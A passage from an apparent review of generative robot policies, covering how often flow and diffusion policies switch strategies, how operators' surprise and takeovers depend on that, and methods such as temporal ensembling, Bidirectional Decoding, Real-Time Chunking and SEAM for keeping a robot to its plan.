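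They suspect that sparse data explain the single clusters. An observation contains so many numbers that a typical set of demonstrations rarely includes two nearly identical observations with conflicting actions. The network can then associate each strategy with details of the scene in which a demonstrator used it, and switch strategies abruptly when those details change.

Results on Kitchen give some support to this idea. Pan and colleagues ran each kind of policy 1,000 times and counted the different orders in which it completed the chores. Flow policies produced a similar variety of orders with random noise and with zero noise, and regression policies and MIP, a deterministic two-step policy, produced a similar variety too. In the deterministic policies, the variety must have come from differences in what the robot observed. An operator who saw a robot begin with the kettle on one run and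 the cupboard on the next could not tell from watching whether a random draw or a small difference in the scene was responsible.

### Where several strategies survive

Standard generative policies do not always collapse. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a flow policy on a simple two-dimensional navigation task with four open passages to the goal. In 100 rollouts, the policy used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a larger test in which 939 of 1,000 rollouts succeeded, using the four passages 188, 242, 267 and 242 times.

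Ma and colleagues also showed that the initial noise influenced which route the policy took. They calculated the average noise behind each route and drew new samples centred on that average. This raised the shares of the two outer routes from 20 and 26 per cent of successful rollouts to 62 and 56 per cent. Control was only partial because neighbouring regions of noise still overlapped heavily.

In theory, a perfectly trained flow policy assigns each strategy a share of its noise equal to that strategy's share of the demonstrations. Ma and colleagues prove this and list what disturbs it in practice, including too few demonstrations, a network of limited capacity and too few steps when generating the action. The navigation results come close to the ideal, but the Push-T results are far from it. The low dimension of robot actions, which Zhang and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation,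 because actions in both tasks consist of two numbers per step. The experiments also differ in the type of policy, the layout of the routes and the length of training, any of which might explain the contrast.

Experiments on physical robots suggest that policies can collapse into a single strategy under some conditions. Jia and colleagues taught a robot to pick up a mug using 100 demonstrations of grasping the rim and 100 of grasping the handle. Across their physical tasks, flow policies drifted towards one strategy when they had few demonstrations or trained for too long. Jia and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to accidental details, such as slight differences in the robot's starting pose or the background, and then repeats the same strategy whenever the test begins in the same way. Pan and colleagues give a similar explanation. Jia and colleagues ran each policy on the mug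 only ten times, so the measured proportions are rough.

Each of these policies learned a narrow task from at most a few hundred demonstrations. Large policies learn from data covering many people, buildings and robots, so similar observations should more often come with different actions. A detailed instruction may narrow the choice again, and so may *fine-tuning*, further training on a small set of demonstrations for one job. The benchmark results cannot show which effect is stronger. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the large flow-based policy mentioned earlier, on the 130 simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. In one group of tasks, it succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs when trained as a regression policy and 95.0 per cent as a flow policy. In a group of longer tasks, the rates were 78.0 and 81.6 per cent. So sampling added little to success on these tasks. But Pan and colleagues did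 not count the strategies, and they leave the extent of multimodality in multi-task policies to future research. Ma and colleagues did not test their method on large policies.

### Rare strategies and reversed ones

A policy that nearly always does the same thing can be harder for an operator to deal with than one that visibly alternates. If a robot uses its second strategy in 12 per cent of rollouts, like the two less uniform Push-T policies, the chance that it won't appear in ten trial runs is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28 per cent. At 1 per cent of rollouts, the chance that it won't appear in 50 trial runs is about 60 per cent, and an operator would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Yet a robot that does the job 200 times a day would use this strategy about twice a day. By the time it first appears, the operator may have watched hundreds of identical runs and have good reason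 to take the unfamiliar movement for a fault.

The same arithmetic applies to the eight Push-T policies that showed only one direction. A policy that goes the same way in all 50 rollouts could still use a second strategy up to about 6 per cent of the time, so it is safer to say that these policies rarely change direction than that they never do.

Retraining creates a different problem because it can reverse a policy's preferred direction. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they changed only the training seed. If both directions are equally likely, as the symmetry of the data suggests, a retrained policy has a one-in-two chance of preferring the opposite direction from its predecessor. Companies retrain robot policies to add demonstrations or repair faults, and an operator might learn of this only as a software update. An operator who had always seen the old policy turn the block clockwise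 could then see the new one always turn it anticlockwise.

If an update changes the robot's strategy, the operator would probably adapt after a few runs, whereas a rare random change can surprise them again months later. The first run after an update could still be dangerous if the person is standing where the arm never used to go. None of these studies observed operators, so their surprise is inferred from how the policies behaved.

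A change in the training method can also shift the balance without reversing it. When Jia and colleagues added a second term to the training loss to bring generated actions closer to the demonstrated ones, the navigation policy used the two central passages more often. Its counts for the four passages were 10, 36, 40 and 4. An operator used to seeing the last passage in about one rollout in four would now see it in about one in 25.

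### Success rates and single rollouts

The usual test scores would not reveal these changes. Coverage in Push-T varied little among the ten standard policies, averaging 95.2 per cent with a standard error of 0.3 points, although some turned the block one way and some the other. Matching the noise changed the split from about 98 to 2 to about 65 to 35, but moved average coverage by only 0.2 points. A developer who compared the old and new versions only by score would see no reason to warn operators about the change.

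Averages can also hide which rollouts succeed. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six vision-language-action policies on 400 pairs of a simulated LIBERO task and a starting state. They ran each pair with one disturbance at a time, such as a shifted camera or altered lighting, and then with all six disturbances together. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5 per cent of pairs succeeded under every single disturbance but failed under all six together. Another 13.75 per cent failed under at least one single disturbance but succeeded under all six. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving an overall difference of a quarter of a percentage point even though the outcome had changed for 27.25 per cent of pairs.

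Those changes compare different test conditions. To examine the effect of random sampling, Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 disturbed rollouts for each of the three policies that sample their actions, using the same starting states and disturbances but a new random seed. In the repeat, the share of combinations that failed only when the disturbances came together moved by at most 2.25 percentage points, and the share that changed in the other direction moved by at most 2.75. These shares measure changed outcomes rather than success rates, but they show how steady an average over 400 combinations can be even when every action chunk is sampled at random.

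Sawada and Kasahara do not report how many individual rollouts changed outcome between the original test and the repeat, and the number can't be worked out from the steady averages. Suppose a policy fails in 10 per cent of 400 rollouts. If the same 40 starting states cause every failure, a repeat changes no outcomes. If failures are random, a repeat again produces about 40, but only about four come from the same starting states as before, so about 72 rollouts, or 18 per cent, change outcome. The failure rate would typically move by about two percentage points, similar to the differences Sawada and Kasahara measured. The average may be enough for a developer choosing between two policies, but an operator needs to know whether a policy that succeeded from a particular starting state yesterday is likely to succeed from it today. Finding out would require running the policy from the same state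 many times and recording the result and route of each rollout.

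## How random choice defeats an operator's prediction

How much a second route matters to an operator depends on what the operator can see, what they believe about the robot and what they have to do. Before learned policies existed, human-factors researchers developed a way to examine these three factors together for machines such as autopilots that switch between a limited number of states.

### A formal test of an interface

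*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, 2002) presents a method for checking whether a machine's interface gives its user enough information to do a task. Its main example is an aircraft autopilot. The analyst first describes the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another. The analyst then describes the interface (which states and events the user can see), the user's model (what the user believes each event will do, usually from training or a manual) and the task (which differences between states the user must track).

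The analyst runs the machine and the user's model side by side through every possible sequence of events, starting from matching states. After each event the machine is in some state *s*, and the user believes it is in some state *u*. The user can follow the machine well enough for the task if

*c*(*s*) = *c*(*u*)

for every pair that can arise, where *c* is the class to which the task assigns a state. The user need not know the exact state as long as they have the right class. Degani and Heymann also look for changes that the machine can make but the user's model omits, and for changes that the model promises but the machine cannot make.

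Suppose a robot arm has a "resume" button. If the arm has been paused for less than a minute, it continues from where it stopped. After a longer pause, it first swings back to its rest position. The display reads "paused" in both cases, so a user who presses the button can be wrong about which movement will follow. The interface fails if someone may be standing beside the arm, because the difference between the two movements then matters for the task.

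Designers can fix this interface by adding a light that warns of the swing, by teaching users the one-minute rule and giving them a clock, or by removing the rule. The light and the clock work because the length of the pause is already set when the user reaches for the button.

### The test applied to a sampled policy

A robot about to reach around a bottle can display the same state before going left or right. No indicator light or clock can show the operator in advance which way it will go, because the route is undecided until the policy makes its random draw. Even an operator with a correct mental model of the robot ("it goes left nine times in ten") will sometimes be wrong when predicting a single reach.

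A policy that makes no random draw can also be unpredictable to an operator if its route depends on details such as which way a bottle's label faces. A display could in principle show the route in advance, but a trained network's rule for choosing it depends on thousands of pixel values, and engineers may have no short description of that rule to put in a manual.

The analogy with an autopilot is weaker in other respects. Often a pilot can see the autopilot's mode only on a display, so a wrong belief about it can last for minutes. An arm moves in plain view, and once the hand is well to the right of the bottle, the operator can see that it isn't passing on the left. Operators therefore correct their error within a second or two, and the danger lies in what they do before then.

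Both routes may also be acceptable. For an operator who only counts delivered cups, left and right belong to the same class, so the interface passes the test whichever route the policy draws. If a colleague is loading a tray to the right of the bottle, the routes belong to different classes, and the same robot and display fail the test. They also fail if the operator may have to take over, because the right correction depends on the route.

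Degani and Heymann's test also doesn't account for probability. A route that the robot takes once in a thousand runs counts the same as one it takes every other run, although an operator would experience them very differently.

### Surprise in bits

Pagliarani and colleagues offer a graded measure. They define the predictability of a motion as

*M* = (1/*N*) log *p*ₕ(*ξ* | *g*, *s*),

where *ξ* is the completed motion, divided into *N* steps, *g* is the robot's actual goal and *s* now stands for the context. The term *p*ₕ is the probability that a human observer, knowing the goal and the context, gives to that motion. A higher value means that the robot moved more as the observer expected. The formula belongs to a proposed framework for trustworthy robots, and they report no experiment that tests it on people.

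For the cup and the bottle, we can reduce the motion to a choice between two routes and leave out the averaging over steps. If the operator gives a route probability *p*, the surprise when the hand takes it is −log₂ *p* *bits*. A fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. If the operator gives the left route a probability of 90 per cent and the right route 10 per cent, a left-hand pass carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a right-hand pass 3.3.

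These probabilities are the operator's beliefs about the robot, and they may be wrong. The table shows how the surprise changes with those beliefs when the robot actually goes right in 10 per cent of runs.

| Probability the operator gives to the right | Surprise at a left pass | Surprise at a right pass | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
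| 1% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.001 bits | 9.97 bits | 1.00 bit |

Average surprise is lowest when the operator's belief matches the robot's real behaviour. An operator who expects either side equally and one who almost rules out the right have the same average. But the first is mildly surprised on every run, while the second is barely surprised on nine runs out of ten and strongly surprised on the other, when the robot goes right.

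Averaging surprise over the steps of a motion also hides such shocks, because the surprise of the choice occurs only in the few steps where the routes diverge. A choice with 3.3 bits of surprise averages 0.08 bits per step over a 40-step motion, which a developer could easily overlook. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour as well, because one unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal runs.

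Most operators would form their expectations by watching the robot. If it goes left 90 per cent of the time and each run is independent, about 35 per cent of operators who watch ten runs (0.9¹⁰) will never see it go right. Another 39 per cent will see it go right once, and 26 per cent will see it do so at least twice. Operators with the same training on the same robot can therefore start work with quite different ideas of what it does. Some real policies use their second route much less than 10 per cent of the time.

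Suppose an operator has seen ten left-hand passes and no right-hand ones. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary run of each kind to the record, gives a right-hand pass a probability of 1 in 12 and a surprise of 3.6 bits. That is close to the 3.3 bits for an operator who knows the true rate. But the rule works only for someone who has thought of the right-hand route. An operator who has never considered it may behave as if its probability were one in a thousand or less, for a surprise of ten bits or more. If so, telling operators that the robot sometimes passes on the right could remove most of the excess surprise, although they still would not know when it will do so.

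Bits measure how improbable an event was for someone, and nobody has established how many of them make an operator reach for the stop button. Pagliarani and colleagues propose to use interventions as evidence of what people expect. They start from the distribution of motions that people demonstrate, *p*_D, and multiply it by the estimated probability that a person would let each motion run:

*p*ₕ(*ξ*) ∝ *p*_D(*ξ*) × *q*(no intervention | *ξ*).

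Suppose people demonstrate left and right equally often, but operators let 95 per cent of the robot's left-hand passes run and only 60 per cent of its right-hand ones. Multiplying each share of the demonstrations by the matching rate gives 0.475 and 0.30, which rescale to 61 per cent for left and 39 per cent for right. The surprise of a right-hand pass rises from 1 bit to about 1.4. This estimate can mislead because people also interrupt motions they fully expected, for instance when the hand is about to knock something over. Pagliarani and colleagues call it a proxy and want researchers to check it against people's own ratings and against how well they anticipate the robot.

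### A takeover, step by step

Expectations matter most when the operator has to decide whether to intervene. *MILE* (2025), a method for training policies from human interventions, assumes that this decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do next. In its user study, ten participants first watched three runs of the initial policy to learn what the robot could do, and were then free to take over at any time. People can learn little about a rare route from three runs. If a policy passes on the left 90 per cent of the time and on the right 10 per cent, 73 per cent of people would see only left-hand passes.

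This hypothetical takeover, which no study has tested, shows how such an expectation could lead to a collision. Seen from above, the bottle and the hand are both circles 8 centimetres across, so they touch if their centres come within 8 centimetres of each other. The hand approaches at 15 centimetres a second. The operator expects it to pass 10 centimetres to the left of the bottle's centre, but this time the policy has randomly selected the right-hand route.

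When the hand is 24 centimetres short of the bottle's centre, it is only 2 centimetres to the right of the line it started on. The operator could easily mistake that for a wobble. If they took over now and steered straight for the left-hand point, the centre of the hand would pass 8.9 centimetres from the centre of the bottle, and the hand would just clear it.

Eight-tenths of a second later, the hand is 12 centimetres short of the bottle's centre and 6 centimetres to the right. The operator now sees the deviation, takes over and steers for the same left-hand point. The straight line to that point passes within 6 centimetres of the bottle's centre, so the hand hits the bottle. Without the takeover, the hand would have continued to a point 10 centimetres to the right of the bottle's centre and stayed at least 9.5 centimetres from it.

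The operator's correction causes the collision, although the same correction would have worked 0.8 seconds earlier, when the operator had little reason to make it. Stopping the arm would have been safe at either moment, because an operator can stop a motion without knowing where it was going.

Stopping the robot takes time, and whether it is a mistake depends on how often real faults look like harmless motions. Suppose the hand drifts right in 11 runs out of 100. In ten of them the policy chose the right-hand route, and in one a fault would lead to a collision. An operator who stops every drift interrupts ten good motions to prevent one collision, which is worthwhile if a collision is more than 11 times as bad as a stop. Even an operator who knows the odds may therefore reasonably stop many good motions, and the robot's variety then slows the work without making it less safe.

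If another robot has the same fault rate but chooses the right-hand route only once in 1,000 runs, a drift to the right is a fault in ten cases out of 11. The operator would see the same movement on both robots but should draw opposite conclusions. Experience with one robot would be a poor guide to the other, or to the same robot after retraining.

A needless correction can also affect the policy after the run ends. *AutoIntervene* and similar systems add the operator's corrections to the training data, where a steer to the left would count as evidence that the right-hand route was wrong. Retraining might then make the policy keep to the left, which would suit this operator, but it might also teach the policy to cross in front of the bottle from the position where the operator took over.

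### Harmless and dangerous surprises

A surprise does harm mainly when people have acted, or go on to act, on a wrong prediction. If the hand passes to the right of the bottle while the operator watches from a desk and both sides are clear, the cup arrives and the operator has learned something. But if a colleague who has watched ten passes on the left is leaning in on the right to straighten a tray, the hand may hit them. The surprise can have the same number of bits in both cases, so the number of bits is a poor measure of the danger.

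The danger depends more on how far someone has acted on their prediction and how much time they have to change course. At 15 centimetres a second, a robot's hand 30 centimetres away takes two seconds to reach a person, which is probably enough time to step back. At half a metre a second, it takes 0.6 seconds. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a fast, close approach can startle people, so their first reaction may be involuntary.

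A lack of surprise can be dangerous too. An operator who has seen the robot use both routes and several odd grasps may mistake a real fault for normal variation. In the formula, an observer who spreads probability over many motions is less surprised by each of them, including faulty ones. Pagliarani and colleagues worry most about people who come to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers, a case that single-session studies cannot capture.

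### Experiments with unpredictable robots

Several experiments have measured how people react to robots that behave inconsistently. They used social robots or simple machines that the experimenters controlled, not manipulation policies that sample their actions.

In the most detailed of these, Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, asked people to guide a small LEGO robot round four checkpoints by voice and have it shoot four balls at a target. The robot had no speech recognition, and a hidden experimenter pressed a button for each command. They recruited 24 students and university staff and analysed 23, because the robot's batteries died during one session. Each person played one round with a humanoid robot and one with a plain wheeled robot, and saw one of four kinds of behaviour:

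- The robot obeyed every command.
- It always turned the wrong way on one particular command.
- It carried out a wrong action on a randomly chosen 30 per cent of commands, then apologised and corrected itself.
- It carried out a wrong action on a randomly chosen 30 per cent of commands and left the error for the participant to fix.

With the randomly erring robots, games took longer, and people gave more commands with shorter gaps between them. Some of this is unrelated to surprise, because a robot that gets 30 per cent of its commands wrong needs more commands. To test patience directly, Mubin and Bartneck also asked participants to help "calibrate" the robot's hearing by saying whether pairs of tones were the same. The tones always differed, and the task ended only when a participant judged a pair identical. People kept going longer for the predictable robots, though the result was borderline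 (*p* = 0.05).

Mubin and Bartneck compared a robot that always got one turn wrong with one that erred at random without correcting itself, which is the comparison closest to an operator's situation. The time people took to give the next command after an error differed significantly between the two (*p* = 0.02), which Mubin and Bartneck interpreted as more patience with the consistent robot. Some participants learned to avoid the faulty command, which they could not have done with the random errors because any command might fail. An operator can likewise work around a robot that always goes right, even if they would prefer it to go left.

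These results are fragile because there were only about six people for each kind of behaviour. The random actions were always errors, whereas both routes past the bottle succeed. The experiment suggests that people tolerate consistent errors better than random ones, but it did not test how they react to random choices between good options.

People may also mind an action more when they cannot see a reason for it. *Data underlying the article* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021), the data set for the paper *I See What You Did There*, describes a video experiment on robots that respond to events around them. Some participants could see what caused the robot's action. For others, the cause was absent or hidden. Those who could not see a cause rated the robot as more unpredictable and less competent, and the unpredictability partly accounted for the lower competence rating.

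An operator cannot see the cause of a route that depends on a random draw, so these ratings may also apply to sampled policies. The researchers suggest that when a person may not know what a robot is responding to, the robot could add actions that make its response predictable. This suits a robot that turns towards a noise better than one whose route depends on a random draw, because the draw leaves the robot nothing in the room to point out.

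Random choice can also make a robot's actions hard to explain. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), participants read six descriptions of household tasks in which a robot did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by about 3.3, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. Participants also rated how useful different explanations were. Those that only named the action averaged 1.5, while those that gave the key circumstances along with a redundant action averaged 4.1. If a robot passed on the right because of a random draw, its software could truthfully report little more than the action and how often it occurs, unless engineers could trace the choice to something in the scene.

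Repeated exposure to a variable robot may also affect where people look. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues varied how much a robot's behaviour changed during sessions with 24 autistic children (*Predictable Robots for Autistic Children*, 2021). The children kept taking part in the activity when the robot was less predictable, but there were signs that they looked less and less at the places that mattered for the activity. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that predictability helps children stay ready to learn. Predictability matters particularly to many autistic people, and the children were learning social skills rather than supervising a machine, so the study doesn't show whether an operator's attention would drift in the same way.

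### When variety seems engaging or human-like

Mubin and Bartneck cite research in which owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo found its unpredictable behaviour engaging, and an earlier study in which an unpredictable robot held people's interest in a competitive game. They suggest that how people react to unpredictability depends on the robot's role. In their own experiment, the robot worked for the participant, much as an operator's robot does, and the participant just wanted it to obey.

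Variety can also make a robot seem more human. Participants in Mubin and Bartneck's experiment rated the unpredictable robots as somewhat more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a theory that would explain such an effect, in which people attribute goals and intentions to an unpredictable machine so that they can predict it better.

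If the theory holds for operators, an operator who sees the hand go right for the first time may conclude that the robot "noticed something" on the left. If the draw was random, that explanation is false, and the operator may then predict a right-hand pass whenever something similar stands on the left. With few right-hand passes to go by, the operator could mistake one or two coincidences for a pattern and keep believing the false rule for a while.

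Small variations in movement are probably less of a problem than a robot arm that arrives on the other side of a bottle. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a review, points out that people cannot repeat an action identically even when they try. Everyone has worked with colleagues whose movements vary by a few centimetres or a fraction of a second. Some researchers deliberately build such variation into robots. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, the humanoid robot iCub replayed a real person's varied eye and head movements in the "humanlike" condition and repeated a single pattern in the "machine-like" one.

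### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how surprised operators are when a generative policy changes its route. Two studies come close. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people in the lobby of a university building watched an arm running a diffusion policy repeatedly put soup cans on a shelf. But they were asked which information would help them decide whether to use such a robot, and the session took only five to ten minutes. In the user study of *REALM* (2025), a red light on an arm running a diffusion policy signaled the participant to choose between two paths, which removed the surprise because the person made the choice.

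Researchers could run the experiment with the standard and noise-matched Push-T policies of Zhang and colleagues, which are about equally competent but differ widely in how often they change direction. Operators could watch ten runs of one policy, then predict the direction of each new run and stop any that looked wrong. Any difference in needless stops between the policies would most likely come from how much their direction varies. The sessions would have to be long because the standard policies rarely change direction, and the experiment would need to record how operators react when they do.

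## Changing strategy in mid-task, and methods that hold the robot to a plan

A robot can surprise its operator by changing route between runs or partway through one. Suppose the arm reaches for the cup in four action chunks, and the first starts to take the hand to the left of the bottle. A basic generative policy produces the next chunk from a new image and fresh initial noise, and keeps no record that the last chunk was heading left. If the new noise leads to a chunk that goes right, the hand swings back across the front of the bottle just after the operator has concluded that it is going left.

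In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this *multimodal bifurcation* and trace it to the independent noise used to generate each chunk. They ran π0.5, a large flow-based policy, on ten long simulated tasks and measured how sharply each action departed from the motion just before it. This jerkiness averaged 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 elsewhere. These averages are not a count of route changes, because a new chunk that keeps the old direction but starts slightly to one side also raises the jerkiness.

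### Four draws in one reach

If every chunk goes left with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all four take the same side is

*P* = *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴.

With an even split, the probability that a run never changes side is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, so seven runs in eight would include at least one change. With a 90/10 split, the probability is about 0.66, so about one run in three would include a change. At 97.6 per cent, the average one-sidedness of the standard Push-T policies described earlier, it is 0.91.

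Real policies should do better than this, because the hand's own movement soon breaks the tie. Suppose that after the first chunk, demonstrators who went left were on average 2 centimetres to the left of the centre line and those who went right were 2 centimetres to the right, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres in each group. If the robot's hand is now 2 centimetres to the left, left-hand demonstrations outnumber right-hand ones at that position by a factor of

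exp(2 × 2 × 2 / 2²) = e² ≈ 7.4.

A policy that copied the demonstrations perfectly would therefore continue left 88 per cent of the time. By the end of the next chunk, when the two groups are 6 centimetres either side of the line, the factor is e¹⁸, or about 66 million. The chance of keeping to one side for all four chunks rises from 12.5 to about 88 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk of switching sides is at the first boundary. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits Chi and colleagues' Push-T results, in which their policy kept to one side within each rollout.

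The tie lasts longer when the policy computes new chunks more often. If it computes one after every action, the hand moves only a quarter of a centimetre between chunks, and the probability of continuing left is 51 per cent. The tie also lasts while the robot's position does not yet show the choice, as when two identical bowls stand one behind the other or the robot pauses before choosing an arm.

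Slow computation has a similar effect. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that keeps moving while the policy computes its next chunk of actions. The current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, but the new one, based on an image taken before the arm had risen much, goes under it. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm has carried out seven more actions, and switching would require a violent change of direction.

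### Longer chunks

An engineer can reduce the number of draws by making the robot execute more of each chunk. If the draws are independent and equally likely to pick either side, two chunks will go to the same side half the time. If one chunk covers the whole reach, the robot cannot switch sides.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, explain the benefit in terms of memory. Many policies receive only the last few observations, partly because a longer history can make them learn false patterns from limited data. Such a policy has no record of which strategy it was following several seconds ago, but the later actions in a chunk still fit the earlier ones.

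They tested the idea on a row of eleven positions. The demonstrator moved forward one position at a time but paused for several steps in the middle, and they measured how closely a learned policy reproduced the pauses. When every forward move succeeded, a policy that executed ten actions per chunk matched the demonstrator exactly, while one that drew a new chunk after every action did worst, at a distance of 4.03 from the demonstrator. When 40 per cent of forward moves failed at random, the order reversed. Drawing a new chunk after every action gave a distance of 0.36. Executing ten actions gave 1.11, because the robot was carrying out plans for positions it had not reached. When 20 per cent of moves failed, five actions per chunk worked best.

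### Averaging overlapping chunks

Chunks usually overlap, because the policy predicts more actions than the robot executes before the next prediction. *Temporal ensembling*, which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the different predictions for the same moment. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the robot executes

*a* = *λa*_new + (1 − *λ*)*a*_old,

with *λ* = 0.5. If both chunks pass the bottle on the left, the average is another left-hand pass. If they pass on opposite sides, the average steers the hand into the bottle, as regression does.

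Several experiments support this account. In the simulated tasks of Zhan and colleagues, temporal ensembling cut jerkiness at the boundaries from 0.195 to 0.031, the smoothest result of any method, but success fell from 94.8 to 82.7 per cent. Black and colleagues built twelve fast-moving simulated tasks, such as throwing and catching, and trained each policy on data from six different experts to expose it to several strategies. Temporal ensembling did badly on these tasks even with no computing delay. On a real two-armed robot with an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, it made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

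Averaging can also help. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm three grasping tasks of increasing difficulty, with 30 trials of each, and scored its progress through each task from 0 to 1. Switching to the newest chunk without smoothing scored 0.825, 0.825 and 0.460, while temporal ensembling scored 0.825, 0.868 and 0.717. A single arm picking up one object may have had few competing strategies, so most averages combined similar motions. Liu and colleagues likewise suspect that averaging helps when successive chunks follow the same strategy and harms when they do not. They found that the best amount of averaging differed greatly between tasks, which makes it hard to choose a safe setting in advance.

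### Choosing the chunk that fits the last one

Bidirectional Decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, selects among chunks instead of averaging them. At each step, the policy draws a batch of chunks, 16 by default. The software compares each one with the chunk it chose last time, over the actions that both cover:

*L*_B = Σ *ρ*^τ ‖*a*_new(*τ*) − *a*_old(*τ*)‖.

Here *τ* counts steps into the future and *ρ* is 0.5, so each action has half the weight of the one before. A low score means the new chunk continues the old plan. A second score is lower for chunks that are close to other samples from the fully trained policy and far from samples from a poorly trained early copy. The software adds the two scores, and the robot executes the first action of the chunk with the lowest total.

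With an even split, 16 draws almost certainly include one on the current side. If each draw has only a 10 per cent chance of continuing the hand's current route, the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. The steep weighting also limits the method, because an action five steps ahead has about 3 per cent of the weight of the next one. Two chunks that separate only later therefore get nearly the same score.

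To test reactivity, Liu and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's actions in Push-T. The policy, VQ-BeT, generates actions by sampling tokens. The table gives its success rates.

| Way of running the policy | No disturbance | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the whole chunk | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Execute the whole chunk, with Bidirectional Decoding | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
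| New chunk after every action | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| New chunk after every action, with averaging | 52.6% | 35.7% | 18.4% |
| New chunk after every action, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Executing whole chunks was 15 points better than drawing a new chunk after every action when there were no disturbances, but 16 points worse under strong disturbances. Bidirectional Decoding improved both methods but did not remove the trade-off. In the undisturbed task, a robot that simply carried out each chunk to the end still beat one that used Bidirectional Decoding at every step, by 64.0 to 54.4 per cent.

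In the headline result, the method improved success by 32 per cent relative to plain sampling across seven simulated tasks with diffusion policies. But both drew a new chunk after every action, the setting in which changes of strategy are most likely. The gain over plain sampling with a sensible chunk length would probably be smaller on tasks where nothing moves unexpectedly.

The real-robot tests used moving objects. In one, a person slowly moved a cup by hand while the robot tried to drop an object into it. Liu and colleagues had deliberately collected varied demonstrations, and with plain sampling the robot often switched back and forth between strategies. In the other test, someone pulled a cup with a string while the robot tried to grasp it. Bidirectional Decoding succeeded about twice as often as each of the alternatives, in 20 attempts per method. The extra samples increased VQ-BeT's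 computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds per decision.

*Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (Malhotra, Liu and Finn, 2025) avoids most of this extra computation by drawing a single chunk and steering it towards the old plan as it forms. After each denoising step, the software measures the weighted distance between the two plans and shifts the new one to reduce it. In Push-T, one steered sample did about as well as 16. Steering improved success by 9 per cent when the target stood still and by 26.5 per cent when it moved at the highest speed. These gains came when the robot drew a new chunk after every action. When it executed 16 actions at a time, steered and unsteered policies performed about equally well.

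Malhotra and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations with low, medium and high variety in object positions and paths. Steering improved success by 6.4, 11.2 and 14.3 per cent respectively, as expected if variety in the data leads to conflicting chunks. But more variety also made the task harder. They tuned the steering strength separately for each task, which an engineer deploying a robot might not be able to do.

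### Real-Time Chunking

Large policies are slow enough that the robot must either stop between chunks or keep moving while the policy computes the next one. *Real-Time Chunking* (RTC), a method by Black and colleagues, keeps the robot moving and treats the new chunk as an *inpainting* problem, like filling a hole in a photograph to match its surroundings. RTC sets the first actions of the new chunk to those the robot will have executed by the time the chunk is ready, and the policy fills in the rest to match.

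In the experiments, the robot executed 50 actions a second, so it got through about six while computing a new chunk. The software therefore "freezes" the first six actions. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old plan and uses the policy's network to calculate how to bring the two closer. If the frozen actions curve to the left of the bottle, a left-hand continuation fits them much better than a right-hand one.

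Six actions cover only 0.12 seconds, and the two routes may hardly differ in that time. Black and colleagues found that the policy could still switch routes, so they also pull the new plan, less strongly, toward the rest of the old one. With chunks of 50 actions and a new chunk every 25, their formula gives the frozen actions a weight of 1 and the next action a weight of 0.88. The weight falls to 0.19 at 0.3 seconds and to zero at half a second.

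In the twelve simulated tasks, RTC did better than Bidirectional Decoding, and its lead grew with the delay. The tests on real robots covered six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match, and took 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time. RTC completed more work per minute than a method that paused between chunks, but the difference was statistically significant only with an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. RTC finished tasks sooner even when the researchers subtracted the pauses, so some of the benefit must have come from better movement.

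RTC has to run part of the network's calculation backwards at every denoising step. SEAM, the method of Zhan and colleagues, replaces this with a simple formula. After each step, it moves the first 20 actions of the new chunk slightly towards the old plan:

*x* ← *x* − 2*λ*(1 − *t*)(*x* − *r*).

*x* is the partly formed chunk, and *r* is the old plan, scaled down to match the remaining noise. The time *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished chunk). With the paper's setting of *λ* = 0.1, the last correction removes a fifth of the remaining gap. If the chunk has already settled on the opposite route from the old plan, that correction acts like a weak average of the two, so SEAM depends on earlier corrections to guide the policy to the old plan's side.

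| Method | Success | Jerkiness at boundaries | Relative cost per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chunks | 94.8% | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.7% | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| RTC | 95.1% | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 1.01 |

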